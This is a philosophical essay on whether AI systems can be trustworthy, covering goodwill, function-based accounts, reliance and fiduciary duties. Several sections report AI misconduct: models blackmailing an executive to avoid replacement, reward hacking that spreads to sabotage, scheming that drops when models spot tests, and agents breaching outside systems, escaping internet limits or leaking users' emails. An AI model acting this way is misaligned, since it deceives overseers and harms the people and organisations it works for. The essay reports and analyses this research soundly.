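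Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, deny that current systems have genuine agency, partly because these systems work within objectives that somebody else programmed. Chai and Railton accept that people still set most of the goals, as a passenger tells a driverless taxi where to go. But the taxi has to find its own way there, and people don't choose all their goals from nothing either. The disagreement matters less for Ruth's purposes than it seems to, because she also gave Sam his goal and needed him to pursue it sensibly.

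Chai and Railton concede to sceptics about machine caring that chatbots lack a unified self, consciousness and affect, and imitate traits such as supportiveness only in a shallow way. But they argue that this may not matter for living under shared norms. Companies and public institutions have no unified psyche or moral emotions of their own, yet the law regulates them and holds them accountable. It is enough that they can pursue goals, cooperate, follow or break norms, and be benefited or harmed. The same could be true of AI agents. When they learn, setbacks in pursuing their goals can work as punishments do. Since any agent with goals needs some security and freedom from interference, AI agents would also have reasons of their own to support rules against coercion and deceit.

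The comparison between AI agents and companies is weaker than it looks, because an AI agent has no people inside it to whom things matter. A company responds to a fine because its directors dislike losing money and its staff fear for their jobs. Its agency may not reduce to theirs, as Chai and Railton say, but it might not respond at all if nothing mattered to any of them.

A setback is also a weak kind of stake. The vacuum cleaner has a setback when its battery dies halfway across the carpet, but nobody supposes that this matters to it. One could reply that mattering comes in degrees, like the other capacities, and begins somewhere between the vacuum cleaner and the dog, but nobody has a good way of saying where. Chai and Railton note how little anyone understands about conscious experience or what it contributes to thought.

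#### Whether the trustee needs a stake

It is doubtful that a machine with something at stake would be a better trustee, though both sides tend to assume so. On Chai and Railton's account, an AI agent's stake is in achieving its own goals, which may lead it to plan to avoid being switched off, deceive the people monitoring it, or quietly gather resources. A home system with nothing to lose has no motive to hide its mistakes from Ruth, but one that could lose access to the house might have such a motive, as a frightened employee does.

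A stake would help a system look after Ruth's letters only if it were a stake in the letters, like the one goodwill gives people. But a system without that stake would look after them just as well if something else made it respond to her reasons just as steadily. Haugeland and Smith would say that nothing else could. Their claim is partly a prediction about behaviour, so we can compare it with how current systems behave.

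### How well models grasp what people want

In *Machine understanding*, a review of the field, Chen, Grimm and colleagues write that language models appear to have some understanding of language. Models' knowledge of people's wishes is also partial. Chai and Railton report a dispute over whether models can work out what others believe and want. Some studies find this ability in large models, and others attribute the results to shallow patterns in the data.

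Models do well when someone has set out the whole problem for them. In *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, Dillion and colleagues (2025) compared advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o with advice from "The Ethicist", a *New York Times* column written by a philosopher. American participants rated the model's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct. Each reader's letter was different, so the model had to apply general values to particular problems. However, the ratings measure how good the advice seemed, which favours fluent writing.

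Models do much worse when they have to find out what matters. *UserBench* (Qian and colleagues, 2025) had models plan trips for simulated users who began with vague requests and revealed their preferences gradually. On average, the models gave an answer that fitted everything the user wanted only 20% of the time, and even the best uncovered fewer than 30% of the preferences by asking. Later models may well do better. A model told that a friend wrote the letters in confidence will probably advise you to keep them shut, but if left alone with a wet box, it might never ask who wrote them. This gap matters because the limited condition on trustees concerned the choices they have to make without help.

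Stating a reason also doesn't guarantee acting on it. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), an Anthropic study, put models from several developers in charge of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the emails revealed that an executive planned to replace the model and was having an affair. Many of the models blackmailed him, some after writing out the ethical objection to doing so. The researchers had designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the results give little evidence of how often such things happen in ordinary use. But they show that a model can produce the right reason and act against it, as Dishaw's ashamed hedge fund manager does.

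### Whether it helps to train a model on reasons

If no list of instructions covers everything, it seems natural to teach a machine the reasons behind the instructions. Chai and Railton argue for this by comparing machines with children. They say designers can impose "guardrails", but even applying a principle takes practical skills that nobody can write down as rules and that children learn through practice. Machines also start without the concern for others that evolution gave humans, so Chai and Railton think the "upbringing" of AI agents needs as much attention as that of children.

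Some experimental evidence supports the idea that reasons affect what a model learns. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) trained a model on programming tasks in which it could cheat to get a high score. After learning to cheat, it also behaved worse in quite different settings, for instance by sabotaging research code. The researchers then repeated the training but told the model that cheating was acceptable in these tasks. It still cheated more than 99% of the time, but the wider misbehaviour fell by 75 to 90%. The model practised the same behaviour both times, but how the training framed that behaviour strongly affected what the model carried over to new situations.

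Schoen and colleagues (2025), in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, tried something closer to teaching. They trained two OpenAI models to reason about written principles against covert action before acting, then tested them in 26 settings unlike those used in training. The share of runs in which one of them, o3, acted covertly fell from 13% to 0.4%. However, neither experiment directly compares a model that learned the reasons for a rule with one that learned only the rule. The results make it plausible that learning the reasons generalises better, but do not show by how much.

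Anthropic has adopted the idea as a policy. In January 2026 it published the constitution it uses to train Claude, its family of models. Apart from a few absolute prohibitions, Anthropic generally favours good judgement over strict rules, and it tries to explain the rules it does include. It argues, for example, that a model trained always to recommend professional help when someone raises an emotional subject, even where this would not help, might generalise from this and come to treat protecting itself as more important than the person it is talking to.

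The constitution also describes a trustworthy agent in terms that Baier might have recognised. It says that Claude should attend to people's underlying goals and unstated standards, stay within what they have authorised, and handle carefully whatever access they have entrusted to it. It adds that people should be able to rightly trust Claude on the evidence available to them, even if Claude has more. Anthropic says it is uncertain whether anything matters to Claude.

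All this states what Anthropic is aiming at and is not evidence of how Claude behaves. Anthropic acknowledges in the document that training is imperfect and may not produce the character described. Chai and Railton have a different reservation about such constitutions, which is that people write them entirely for people. They doubt that AI agents, if they came to have interests of their own, would go on cooperating under terms that gave them no standing.

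### Overreach in 2026

Several incidents in 2026 resembled the babysitter's purple paint, but the consequences were far more serious. In July, OpenAI was testing its agents' computer security skills when some of them broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and had no part in the test. OpenAI described the episode in August in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published its own investigation the same month. METR found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. According to METR, they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers.

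Nobody had entrusted Hugging Face's systems to the agents. Either the agents did not realise that the company was off limits, and so misunderstood the scope of their task, or they realised it and did not care enough to stop. METR's finding about their aim doesn't settle which, since an agent absorbed in the scoring might never have considered whose computers it was using, or might have considered it and given it no weight. Dishaw's journalist and her colleague differed in much the same way, though both could have told their parents the same lie. About 500 agents did not take part, but they may have been busy with something else rather than respecting the limit.

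In a comparable case, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during security tests that were wrongly set up, as Anadolu Agency reported in July. A third possible explanation here is that an agent understood and respected its instructions, but the test's set-up gave it good reason to think a real target was part of the exercise. The mistake would then lie with the people who set the test's limits. Similarly, a sitter whom Ruth sends to the wrong house has not overreached by letting himself in. This explanation would not cover an agent that carried on after finding signs that the target was real.

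The clearest evidence about scope comes from tests of OpenAI's newest models. The Next Web reported in September that the UK's AI Security Institute had tested GPT-6 Astra before its release, in a fully simulated environment and with some safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed an unrequested attack on targets outside its task, compared with 6.3% for an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Later that month Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

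A failure to understand seems less likely here. Astra is much more capable than its predecessor, so it would be surprising if it were worse at working out what a task includes. Greater ability could also explain the figures differently, since the older model may have attempted such attacks but failed more often to complete them. Either way, the comparison counts against the hope that machines will keep to their limits once they are clever enough to understand them. The phrase "did not reliably" also suggests that understanding was not the main problem. A model that usually keeps to its scope can evidently represent it, and something else seems to have outweighed that scope when the model exceeded it, although some lapses may have occurred where the limits were hard to read.

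In a further incident on 20 September, according to the Press Trust of India, an OpenAI agent in training got past restrictions on its internet access and put a question to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause other training and tool use for its most capable models until it had more safeguards. A person who did this would almost certainly know that the restriction was meant to keep him in. We can't be as sure that the agent knew this, since it may have treated the restriction as one more obstacle to getting the answer, without asking whether it was there as a prohibition.

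These cases show that a system can pursue a task with great skill while the task's limits constrain it too little. They don't show that the agents lacked a stake in anything, because hatred of Hugging Face, indifference to it, or a sincere wish to do well in the test would each have produced the same break-in.

### Behaving well in a recognised test

Developers try to find such failings by testing models before release. This works only if a model behaves in the test as it would elsewhere, and models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, Needham and colleagues (2025) collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 sources, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best of the models tested, which are now more than a year old. It scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92,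 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

Recognising a test also seems to change what models do. In one version of the blackmail study, the researchers asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether its situation was real. It blackmailed the executive in 55.1% of the runs where it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5% of the runs where it concluded that it was being tested. This is only a correlation, since whatever led the model to one conclusion might also have affected its behaviour. But Schoen and colleagues altered how aware their models were of being tested, and found that more awareness led to less covert action. Part of the fall from 13% to 0.4% may therefore have come from models being better at spotting tests.

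A small calculation shows how much this weakens the evidence. Suppose a home system is one of two kinds, and Ruth thinks them equally likely. The steady kind always respects her limits. The other kind respects them whenever it recognises a test, and otherwise breaks them half the time. If it recognises a test with probability *r*, it passes any given test with probability

1 − (1 − *r*)/2.

When *r* is 0.8, this comes to 0.9, and the chance that the system passes fifty separate tests in a row is about 0.005. Fifty clean results would then leave Ruth almost certain that she had the steady kind. When *r* is 0.99, the chance of passing each test is 0.995 and the chance of passing all fifty is about 0.78. The same fifty results would lower her estimate that she had the bad kind only from 50% to about 44%. If the system recognised every test, they would tell her nothing at all. (The numbers are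 invented, and the tests would have to be independent of one another.)

Mr Hale had the same difficulty with the nurse who left his gold watch alone because of the camera, though he at least knew where the camera was. A model's bad behaviour in a test can also mislead. A pilot who crashes a simulator out of curiosity may be safe with passengers, and a model that suspects a simulation may do things it would not do to a real company. This does not excuse the harm at Hugging Face, which was real even though a test led to it.

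Developers can make their tests more realistic and can also look inside the model. Chai and Railton point out that neural networks are opaque, but so are human minds, and researchers can examine a network in ways that nobody can examine another person. If researchers could reliably find the part of a model's processing that detects a test, they could suppress it and see whether the good behaviour lasted. Ruth could also ask what the system had done in other people's houses when something went wrong, as she did with Sam. But that record would reveal the bad kind of system only after it had ruined somebody's letters.

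## Machine trustworthiness without goodwill

Ruth may never learn what motives her home system has, or whether it has any. Some philosophers think a machine could be trustworthy anyway, because trustworthiness does not depend on feelings or motives. In *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, Simion and Kelp (2023) start from published lists of the properties that governments and technology companies say trustworthy AI has, such as safety, fairness and explainability. Such a list may identify the right machines without explaining why a property like explainability belongs on it.

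Goodwill would explain trustworthiness in people, but Simion and Kelp think we can ask whether a self-driving car is trustworthy without first asking whether it has a will. Hawley's account looks more promising because it relies on commitments, which require no particular motive. But machines make no promises, and if a machine's commitments come from its design, a machine that works badly because it was badly designed still meets them. Simion and Kelp imagine a cancer-detection program that cannot recognise the simplest tumours because of a design flaw. It works exactly as designed, but it is clearly less trustworthy than a program that finds them.

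### How a function yields an obligation

On Simion and Kelp's account, to be trustworthy is to be disposed to meet one's obligations. A machine's obligations come from its functions, in these steps:

1. Hearts pumped blood in our ancestors, which benefited them and helps to explain why hearts still exist. Pumping blood is therefore the heart's *etiological function*, a function that comes from a history of success.
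2. A function sets a standard for working properly. A heart works properly when it beats in the way that reliably gets blood pumped in normal conditions. Otherwise it is malfunctioning.
3. So there are facts about how a heart ought to work, although it has no intentions.
4. The same is true of artefacts. Knives still exist partly because earlier knives cut things, so a knife ought to cut. It also has a *design function*, which comes from its maker's intentions.
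5. AI systems can have functions of both kinds, and they ought to work as those functions require. If the two conflict, the etiological function takes priority.

The flawed cancer program meets the standard set by its design. But people keep building such programs partly because earlier ones found tumours, so this one ought to find them too. It is less trustworthy because it can't.

This account can distinguish trustworthiness from reliability even in a simple object. Suppose Ruth uses an old alarm clock as a paperweight. The clock malfunctions if it fails to ring, but not if it slides off the desk after years of reliably holding down papers. In *Trustworthy AI*, their replies to critics, Kelp and Simion (2024) argue that a machine's functions entitle you to demand good work from it, whereas you could not demand a colleague's spare lunch. On this view, it may not be absurd to say that a machine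 betrayed you.

The "ought" in this argument may be too weak for that. A failing heart isn't working as it ought to, but it hasn't wronged anyone. Dong-yong Choi objects that having a function does not oblige a machine to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion answer that the obligation is conditional. A satnav that nobody installs breaks no obligation, because it only has to guide drivers when it is working normally in normal conditions. Their answer explains when the obligation applies, but not whether the satnav owes anything to anyone.

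Carter (2023) argues in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI* that critics should concede that machines can have such obligations, since otherwise they must deny either that machines have functions or that functions create norms. But one can accept both and still say that trust involves another kind of norm, which gives somebody a complaint against the trustee who breaks it. When the alarm clock fails to ring, Ruth has a complaint against the shop rather than the clock.

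### Degrees of trustworthiness

Simion and Kelp measure trustworthiness one task at a time. A machine is *maximally* trustworthy at a task if it has the strongest possible disposition to meet its obligations to do that task, and its degree of trustworthiness depends on how close it comes to this. Calling it trustworthy outright means that it comes close enough on all the tasks that matter in the conversation. This threshold varies in *breadth* (which tasks count) and *depth* (how strong the disposition must be for each). If we call George a trustworthy babysitter, the word "babysitter" largely settles which tasks count. The speaker's interests also matter, since a doctor's patients and the people who run her hospital may have different tasks in mind.

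*Trust as Entrusting* gives no numerical scale, but invented figures can show how the threshold works. Suppose one home system properly handles 99% of leaks and 90% of strangers at the door, while another properly handles 95% of each. If Ruth asks only about leaks and requires 98%, only the first is trustworthy. If she asks about both and requires 94% on each, only the second is.

This also helps show which requirements on the official lists apply to a given system. Simion and Kelp think that a system for scoring credit applications probably ought to be explainable, because people need to know why a bank refused them a mortgage and how to improve their score. A diagnostic program may not need to be explainable to patients, who could understand little of a complicated diagnosis however much information they were given.

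### Carter's dilemma

Carter accepts much of the account but doubts that it extends far beyond the cancer program. That program has a *representational* function, which is to describe images correctly. Many AI systems have other functions. Google DeepMind optimised AlphaCode to write useful code, and YouTube optimised its recommendation system to keep people watching, which brings in advertising money. Researchers have found that the YouTube system recommends a disproportionate number of conspiracy videos.

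If all functions create obligations that bear on trustworthiness, then YouTube's system is maximally trustworthy as long as it keeps people watching, which Carter finds unacceptable. If only representational functions do, then most AI systems turn out not to be trustworthy, and the account gives no way to distinguish YouTube's system from AlphaCode, since neither has a representational function. Carter asks for an addition to the account that would separate useful systems like AlphaCode from harmful ones, but he does not offer a new theory.

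Kelp and Simion reply that all functions count, and the result for YouTube is correct once we say what the system is trustworthy *at*. It is trustworthy at keeping people watching, but not at preventing conspiracy theories, which was never its function. They compare it to a gang member who promptly carries out a murder his boss ordered. He is a trustworthy gang member, even though the act is abhorrent. In their view, moral norms govern whether and how we should use the recommendation system, but do not affect how trustworthy it is.

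The comparison leaves out the truster. The gang member is trustworthy *to his boss*, but not to the victim's family. Likewise, YouTube's owners entrust the system with their advertising income, while a viewer entrusts it with choosing what to watch next. Jones's definition of trustworthiness includes both the truster and the domain, whereas Simion and Kelp's includes only the task. They could add the truster, but they would have to explain how a viewer's interests create obligations for a system that exists because it benefits somebody else.

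### Obligations from social practices

Rune Nyrup raises a similar objection in *Trustworthy AI: a plea for modest anthropocentrism* (2023). He thinks Simion and Kelp's account suits simple tools such as knives, whose functions usually serve the person using them. But companies can also build systems whose functions work against the people who use them. For instance, a credit-scoring system can serve a lender well by being accurate on average, even if it makes more mistakes about a small minority of applicants.

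Nyrup keeps the idea that trustworthiness is a disposition to meet obligations, but changes where a machine's obligations come from. He derives them from the norms that *should* govern its role in a social practice, taking into account how the machine changes that practice. Medical diagnosis, for example, identifies disease and also helps patients make informed decisions about treatment. A program that gives no explanations may do no harm if doctors still understand a patient's case well enough to explain it themselves. But if they rely on the program so heavily that they lose this understanding, it ought to provide explanations. So the program's obligations can change with the doctors' understanding, even if its design and function stay the same. Nyrup calls his view modest because it doesn't require the program to be conscious or morally responsible.

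Kelp and Simion object that a practice may itself be harmful. If the purpose of recommending videos is to offer people something watchable, YouTube's system could fulfill that purpose perfectly while spreading conspiracy theories. Nyrup suggests that we might count something as a social practice only if it benefits everyone or lets people hold one another properly accountable. Kelp and Simion reply that recommending videos on YouTube may then not be a social practice, which would leave Nyrup with no source for the system's obligations. They also find it implausible that moral norms apply to factory machines just because the machines have taken over human work.

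The objection about factory machines is less convincing. It seems natural to say, without blaming a robot arm, that it ought not to crush the hand of the person beside it and is untrustworthy if it might. The objection about harmful practices is harder to answer, because Nyrup needs to know what purpose a practice ought to serve before he can say what a machine in it ought to do. He accepts that his account will need moral commitments. Simion and Kelp avoid them, but they then have to call YouTube's system trustworthy at something its viewers may not want.

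### A home system that works against its owner

Suppose the company that makes Ruth's home system designed it to call whichever plumber pays the largest commission. When the pipe bursts, the system works as its makers intended and calls a slow, expensive plumber.

On Simion and Kelp's account, we would have to ask why such systems continue to exist. Customers buy them to protect their houses, but the commissions may also keep the company in business. Each benefit could give the system an etiological function, and the account has no rule for conflicts between such functions. Simion and Kelp could say that the system is not a trustworthy *house-sitter*, since protecting the house is part of that job. They could not say this so easily about a product that survived only because its customers never noticed how badly it served them.

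Nyrup can give a clearer answer. A house-sitter should choose a plumber for the owner's sake, so a machine in that role should too, however it was designed or sold. This seems right, and it doesn't require the machine to wish Ruth well.

### When no function settles what to do

Now suppose the company is honest, and Ruth tells the system to look after things while she is away. It finds the wet envelopes, which contain letters that her friend wrote in confidence. What it ought to do depends on how we describe its function. If its function is to limit water damage, it works properly by having the plumber open every envelope, even though that is wrong. If its function is to look after whatever customers leave with it in the way they would want, it fails if it has the envelopes opened. But no fixed routine could reliably fulfil this broader function.

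So the machine still needs to understand why things matter, as part of its competence. Simion and Kelp can accept this, since their account does not rule out obligations that only a machine with such understanding could meet. The machine does not have to care about the letters, unless Haugeland and Smith are right that nothing can understand without caring.

The restriction to normal conditions is harder to accommodate. Normal conditions are those in which a kind of thing proved useful enough to survive. For home systems, they may well include leaks, but probably not a stranger's secrets in an unlabelled box. If the system has no obligations outside normal conditions, the account gives no guidance in unexpected cases like Baier's sealed mailbox.

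New kinds of machine present a related difficulty. They have no history of success, so their obligations would have to come from their design alone. If the flawed cancer program had been the first of its kind, it might therefore have counted as perfectly trustworthy.

Nyrup's account does better here because the role of house-sitter includes dealing sensibly with surprises. But a machine in that role would still have to work out what the owner would want, or have a person nearby who could.

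### Thin trustworthiness in care work

Care robots are a test case for how much of a human role a machine can take over without goodwill. *Trusting the (un)trustworthy?* (Llorca Albareda, Liedo and Martínez-López, 2025) distinguishes three levels of trust: rational, motivational, and personal or intimate. It argues that social care robots can be trustworthy at the rational level and at a "thin" motivational level, but that people cannot have intimate relationships with them. Some care, especially of highly dependent people, requires intimacy, but much of what happens in a care home or hospital does not.

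Mr Hale wants his water moved within reach at night. A robot that does this reliably might meet the rational standard. If it also stops cleaning the floor when he cries out, because his needs have priority over its other tasks, it has something that functions as a motive. That is one way to understand thin motivation, and it is close to Jones's idea of responding to another person's dependence. But if Mr Hale is frightened of dying and wants someone to sit with him who cares whether he dies, the robot cannot give him that. As with the husband who stayed out of duty, keeping every undertaking would not be enough.

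Llorca Albareda and colleagues therefore recommend asking about *sociotechnical trust* in teams of people and robots. The robot could fetch the water and leave Nora more time to sit with her patients. Simion and Kelp would not need separate levels here, because they could say that the robot is obliged to bring water but not to offer companionship. But dividing trust into levels shows what Mr Hale would lose if the hospital kept the robot and dismissed Nora.

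A team can also fail even when each member does its part. On Mr Hale's ward, for example, the robot might answer every bell so promptly that no nurse learns he is frightened. Fei Song proposed that we trust networks in which the members capable of goodwill are trustworthy and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion object that such a network could still treat some groups unjustly.

### Reliance as the basic idea

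Andrea Ferrario (2025) sets motives aside more completely in *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. He starts from reliance and treats trust as a measure of how efficient it is. The less you monitor something you rely on, and the more you expect to gain from it, the more you trust it.

Ferrario's example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to help decide whether X-rays show COVID-19. Bob's reliance is *appropriate* when he follows the system's correct answers and overrules its mistakes. Suppose, using invented figures, that the system is right about 90 of 100 scans. Bob follows it on 85 of those and overrules it on 6 of the 10 it gets wrong, so his reliance is appropriate in 91 cases. In Ferrario's story, Bob studies the documentation, interrupts colleagues for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues rely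 on the system just as appropriately with far less effort, so they trust it more.

Reliance should also be *calibrated*, which means that people rely on the system because of its actual capabilities, such as accuracy, safety and fairness. Ferrario defines trustworthiness as the capability that gives people reasons to rely on a system with a high level of trust. Checking can be worthwhile on this view because what Bob learns now may justify checking less later.

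These ideas are attractive partly because researchers could test them without agreeing on whether machines have motives. Ferrario suggests comparing an ordinary diagnostic system with one that explains its answers, to see whether doctors who use the explanations come to rely on the system more appropriately and check it less. Their trust might fall at first because reading explanations takes time. He acknowledges that nobody has yet tested the quantitative model systematically.

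Ferrario's measure has some odd results for people. It implies that Kant's neighbours trusted him, since they never checked on him. It also implies that the man whose only doctor was a drunk may have trusted that doctor more than Ruth trusted Sam. In the earlier figures, the sick man expected to gain 20 from treatment, and Ruth expected to gain about 13 from an ordinary stay. If neither did any monitoring, the sick man's trust comes out higher, even though he gave the doctor only a one in five chance of success. It is strange to describe him as trusting the doctor so much, even if Ferrario can say that his reliance was not calibrated because desperation caused it rather than the doctor's ability. The measure seems better suited to deciding how much to check a machine than to explaining what people ordinarily mean by trust.

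### If "trustworthy" meant "reliable for good reasons"

We could call a machine trustworthy as long as it is reliable for reasons that would justify people in relying on it. This is close to Ferrario's view, and it would let Ruth compare home systems without first settling whether anything matters to them. It would also exclude a system that behaves well only when it recognises a test, because what makes it reliable disappears when the test ends. Investigators would still have to find the mechanism that produces a system's good behaviour, but they would not have to look for a motive.

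Kelp and Simion see a further practical benefit in calling machines trustworthy. Some diagnostic systems now detect certain cancers much better than doctors, and patients who don't trust them may refuse to rely on them. That is a good reason to tell patients how well the systems perform, but not to choose a particular theory of trustworthiness. By contrast, Kerasidou, Kerasidou and colleagues argue in *Before and beyond trust* that focusing on trust as the basis of the public's relationship with medical AI is "at best, ineffective, at worst, inappropriate".

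With this narrower meaning, we could no longer use "trustworthy" to say that a trustee recognises our dependence as a reason to act, or that we would have a complaint against the trustee if it failed us. Mr Hale could call both Nora and the robot trustworthy, but he would need another word for what only Nora can give him. The word would also stop implying that the trustee is on our side. Ruth might have excellent evidence that her home system will get a plumber to the house within the hour, even if it does so to earn a commission. If she saw "trustworthy" on the box, she would still need to ask what the system was reliable at, and for whom.

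## Trust in the people and companies behind a machine

Ruth's home system earns a commission only because people at the company made a deal with the plumbers. She could reproach the company for that deal, but it would be odd to reproach the machine. Perhaps, then, she relied on the machine but trusted only the people who designed it, sold it to her and keep it running.

This view avoids most of the difficulties about machine motives. A company's staff can wish Ruth well or cheat her, the company can make promises and pay damages, and people already trust institutions such as airlines. It also answers Ryan's worry that calling machines trustworthy lets their makers escape blame. One difficulty for the view is that nobody at the company knows about the letters on Ruth's floor.

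### Trust in the machine, its makers, or both

Researchers at Google and Google DeepMind have developed a version of the view that covers both the machine and its makers. In *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) argue that users may trust an assistant, its developers, or both, and that in each case they expect competence and *alignment*, meaning a fit with their own values and interests. An assistant deserves trust if it can do what it is supposed to do and is aligned with its users. This requires developers who are able to build such an assistant and whose motives and commitments lead them to do so. Manzini and colleagues consider only the developers' motives, because they accept that a machine has none and cannot literally betray anyone.

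In one example, a user thinks of her assistant as a friend who books holidays to suit her, but its developers designed it to favour airlines and hotels that paid for access to her. The assistant is working as they intended, so the fault lies with their intentions. In another, an assistant gives dangerous medical advice because its developers trained it on a forum where amateurs discuss their illnesses. They may have meant well but done the job badly.

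In *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*, Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) also accept that current systems lack goodwill and moral obligations, but they place the trust in the system itself. They propose a separate notion of trust for AI, which depends on reliability and on ethically important features such as fairness, transparency and respect for people's autonomy. Designing a system involves choices about values, such as which categories to sort people into and how much accuracy to give up for clearer explanations. Some programs that detect skin cancer, for instance, do much worse on dark skin, and a good average score can hide this.

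Zanotti and colleagues compare trusting AI with asking a colleague, Jessie, to hold a rickety ladder. The climber can't be certain that Jessie will hold on, but Jessie's obligation not to let go on purpose gives the climber some assurance beyond Jessie's past record. They think values built into an AI system can give its users a similar assurance.

Unlike Jessie, a program can't recognise an obligation or answer for breaking it. Its fairness is a fact about how it works, which its makers could change in the next update, so a patient who counts on it staying fair is counting on them. Zanotti and colleagues consider the objection that their notion takes responsibility away from people. They reply that the alternative, stretching "reliance" to include ethics, carries the same risk, because it leaves ethics for engineers to settle at the design stage. This may be so, but the patient still doesn't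 know whom to complain to. Their notion is more useful for working out what to demand from a system than for working out who is responsible for providing it.

### Fiduciary duty

The law has long had rules for people who leave their affairs in someone else's hands. A *fiduciary* is a person or firm with discretion over another's interests and a legal duty to use it for that other person's benefit. A lawyer handling a client's case is one, and so is someone managing money for an orphan. The client usually can't judge each decision, for the same reason that Baier couldn't list acceptable ways of clearing a drain. So the law imposes general duties:

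- *Loyalty* means acting for the client rather than for oneself or a rival, and taking no secret profit.
- *Care* means showing the competence and diligence that one could reasonably expect of someone in that role.
- *Confidentiality* means not revealing the client's information, or using it for other purposes, without permission.

American agency law, which governs people who act on another's behalf, adds duties to tell the client important facts and to stay within the authority given. The second duty is a legal version of the rule against overreach.

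Loyalty requires more than not harming the client. A lawyer who uses a client's secrets to trade shares has been disloyal even if the client loses nothing. This strict rule suits the relationship because abuse is hard to detect, as Baier noted, and a court can more easily find out whether money changed hands than whether bad advice was dishonest.

The law does not require affection, so a lawyer who dislikes her client can still fulfil every duty. The law also relies openly on fear of penalties. Cheong, Hua and colleagues, in *AI Agents Are Not Ready to be Agents*, observe that people are not naturally loyal, and that agency law gives them a selfish reason to be loyal by putting their income, reputation and sometimes freedom at risk. Baier could accept such penalties if they were just, though she would hope that a good lawyer had other motives too.

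### Three proposals from 2026

Legal scholars suggested a decade ago that digital platforms should owe fiduciary duties to their users, but the idea never became established in law. It has returned because people now hand whole tasks to AI agents.

*Designing Loyalty* (Genasci Smith, Wu and King, 2026), a brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, proposes that the developers who train AI models and the deployers who turn them into services should owe users a duty of loyalty. The software would owe nothing, since it is not a legal person and has no money to pay damages. The duty would apply only when an agent acts with authority the user has delegated, and only within that task. It would include at least four obligations: to disclose commercial ties that could influence the agent, not to steer users towards partners in ways that seriously damage users' interests, to get informed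 consent before using their data for anything else, and to get explicit consent before certain high-stakes actions.

They think disclosure alone would achieve little. A user who reads that a travel agent "may receive commissions" still doesn't see the cheaper hotel it passed over. They also think the duty would require a new statute or regulation, and they urge Congress to legislate. Existing agency law is unlikely to impose the duty, because it requires the client to have direct control over the agent, and users don't have direct control over a developer. They would start with health care and finance, where firms already have to balance duties to clients against duties to shareholders.

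Marks, in *AI Fiduciaries and the Law*, thinks courts can begin recognizing fiduciary duties for AI without new legislation, because they have always identified fiduciary relationships from the facts of the case. He would ask how a company markets and designs its system, how the system presents itself, and how users rely on it. The deployer would owe the duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality. His most original claim is that a system's own output can create the duty. If it tells a lonely user that it will always put her first, the company may owe her loyalty even if no employee wrote that sentence. In Hawley's terms, the system's output would be a commitment that the company has to keep.

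The two proposals would cover different systems. A companion chatbot that never books or buys anything has no delegated authority, so the Stanford duty would not apply, but Marks's proposal would bar its owner from exploiting the user's emotional dependence. The Stanford proposal easily covers a plain booking tool that isn't presented as being on anyone's side, while Marks's covers it less clearly.

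Cheong and colleagues are more pessimistic. They argue that AI agents cannot meet the duties of agency law, and that its usual remedies don't work on them. They ran no tests for the paper, but they collect results from other studies, one of which two of them helped to write:

- Of 23 language models that one team tested in commercial recommendation, most favoured sponsored products over cheaper equivalents and hid the sponsorship.
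- In another study, agents disclosed 124 emails containing such things as bank details and medical records after someone other than their owner called the request urgent.
- An agent in the same study reset an entire mail server in order to delete one email.
- The computing resources that a model used on the same programming task varied by up to 30 times between attempts, so users could not learn the cost in advance.

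These results show that such failures happen but don't measure how often they happen in ordinary use, and Cheong and colleagues expect the results to change as models improve. Their structural argument, which will last longer, is that agency law assumes one client and one agent, while a trainer, a host, an application developer and the user all shape what an AI agent does. When it harms someone, it may be impossible to tell which of them was at fault. Software also has no income or reputation to lose, so the threat of a lawsuit cannot make it loyal.

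The point about lawsuits does not apply to the other two proposals, because they put the duty on companies that have plenty to lose. The point about shared control is harder to answer. Cheong and colleagues suggest using statutes to divide duties along the supply chain, keeping logs of who shaped the system's behaviour, and sometimes making a company prove it was not at fault.

They also want builders to tell users plainly that an agent is not a fiduciary and owes them no loyalty. Marks, by contrast, thinks companies should not be able to disclaim these duties in standard terms of service. A prominent warning that changed how people relied on the system might satisfy both. But if a company prints the warning and still lets the system talk like a devoted friend, Marks seems right that the warning should not release the company from its duties.

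### A clinic that pays for patients

Suppose Mr Hale, now at home, asks an AI agent to find a clinic to check his wound. A booking company runs the agent on a model that it rents from a developer. The agent can read his email and calendar and can spend up to 200. It books him into the Northgate clinic, which pays the company 40 for every patient. Another clinic is nearer, charges 60 less and could have seen him three days sooner. (The clinic and the figures are invented.)

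Mr Hale entrusted the company with the choice of clinic, some of his money and his medical details. He will entrust his wound to the clinic's staff, not the company. He has probably never heard of the model's developer, but his details pass through the model, so his privacy is partly in the developer's care too.

If the company instructed the agent to prefer clinics that pay, it was plainly disloyal. The Stanford proposal would count this as hiding a commercial tie and steering Mr Hale against his interests, and Marks would treat the payment as a kickback. The developer's position is less clear. It didn't know about Northgate, but if it knew that its model would follow such instructions and still rented the model out for medical bookings without safeguards, it arguably failed to take care. Northgate paid to influence a choice that was supposed to be made for Mr Hale's sake, which gives him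 a reason to doubt its staff when they ask for his trust.

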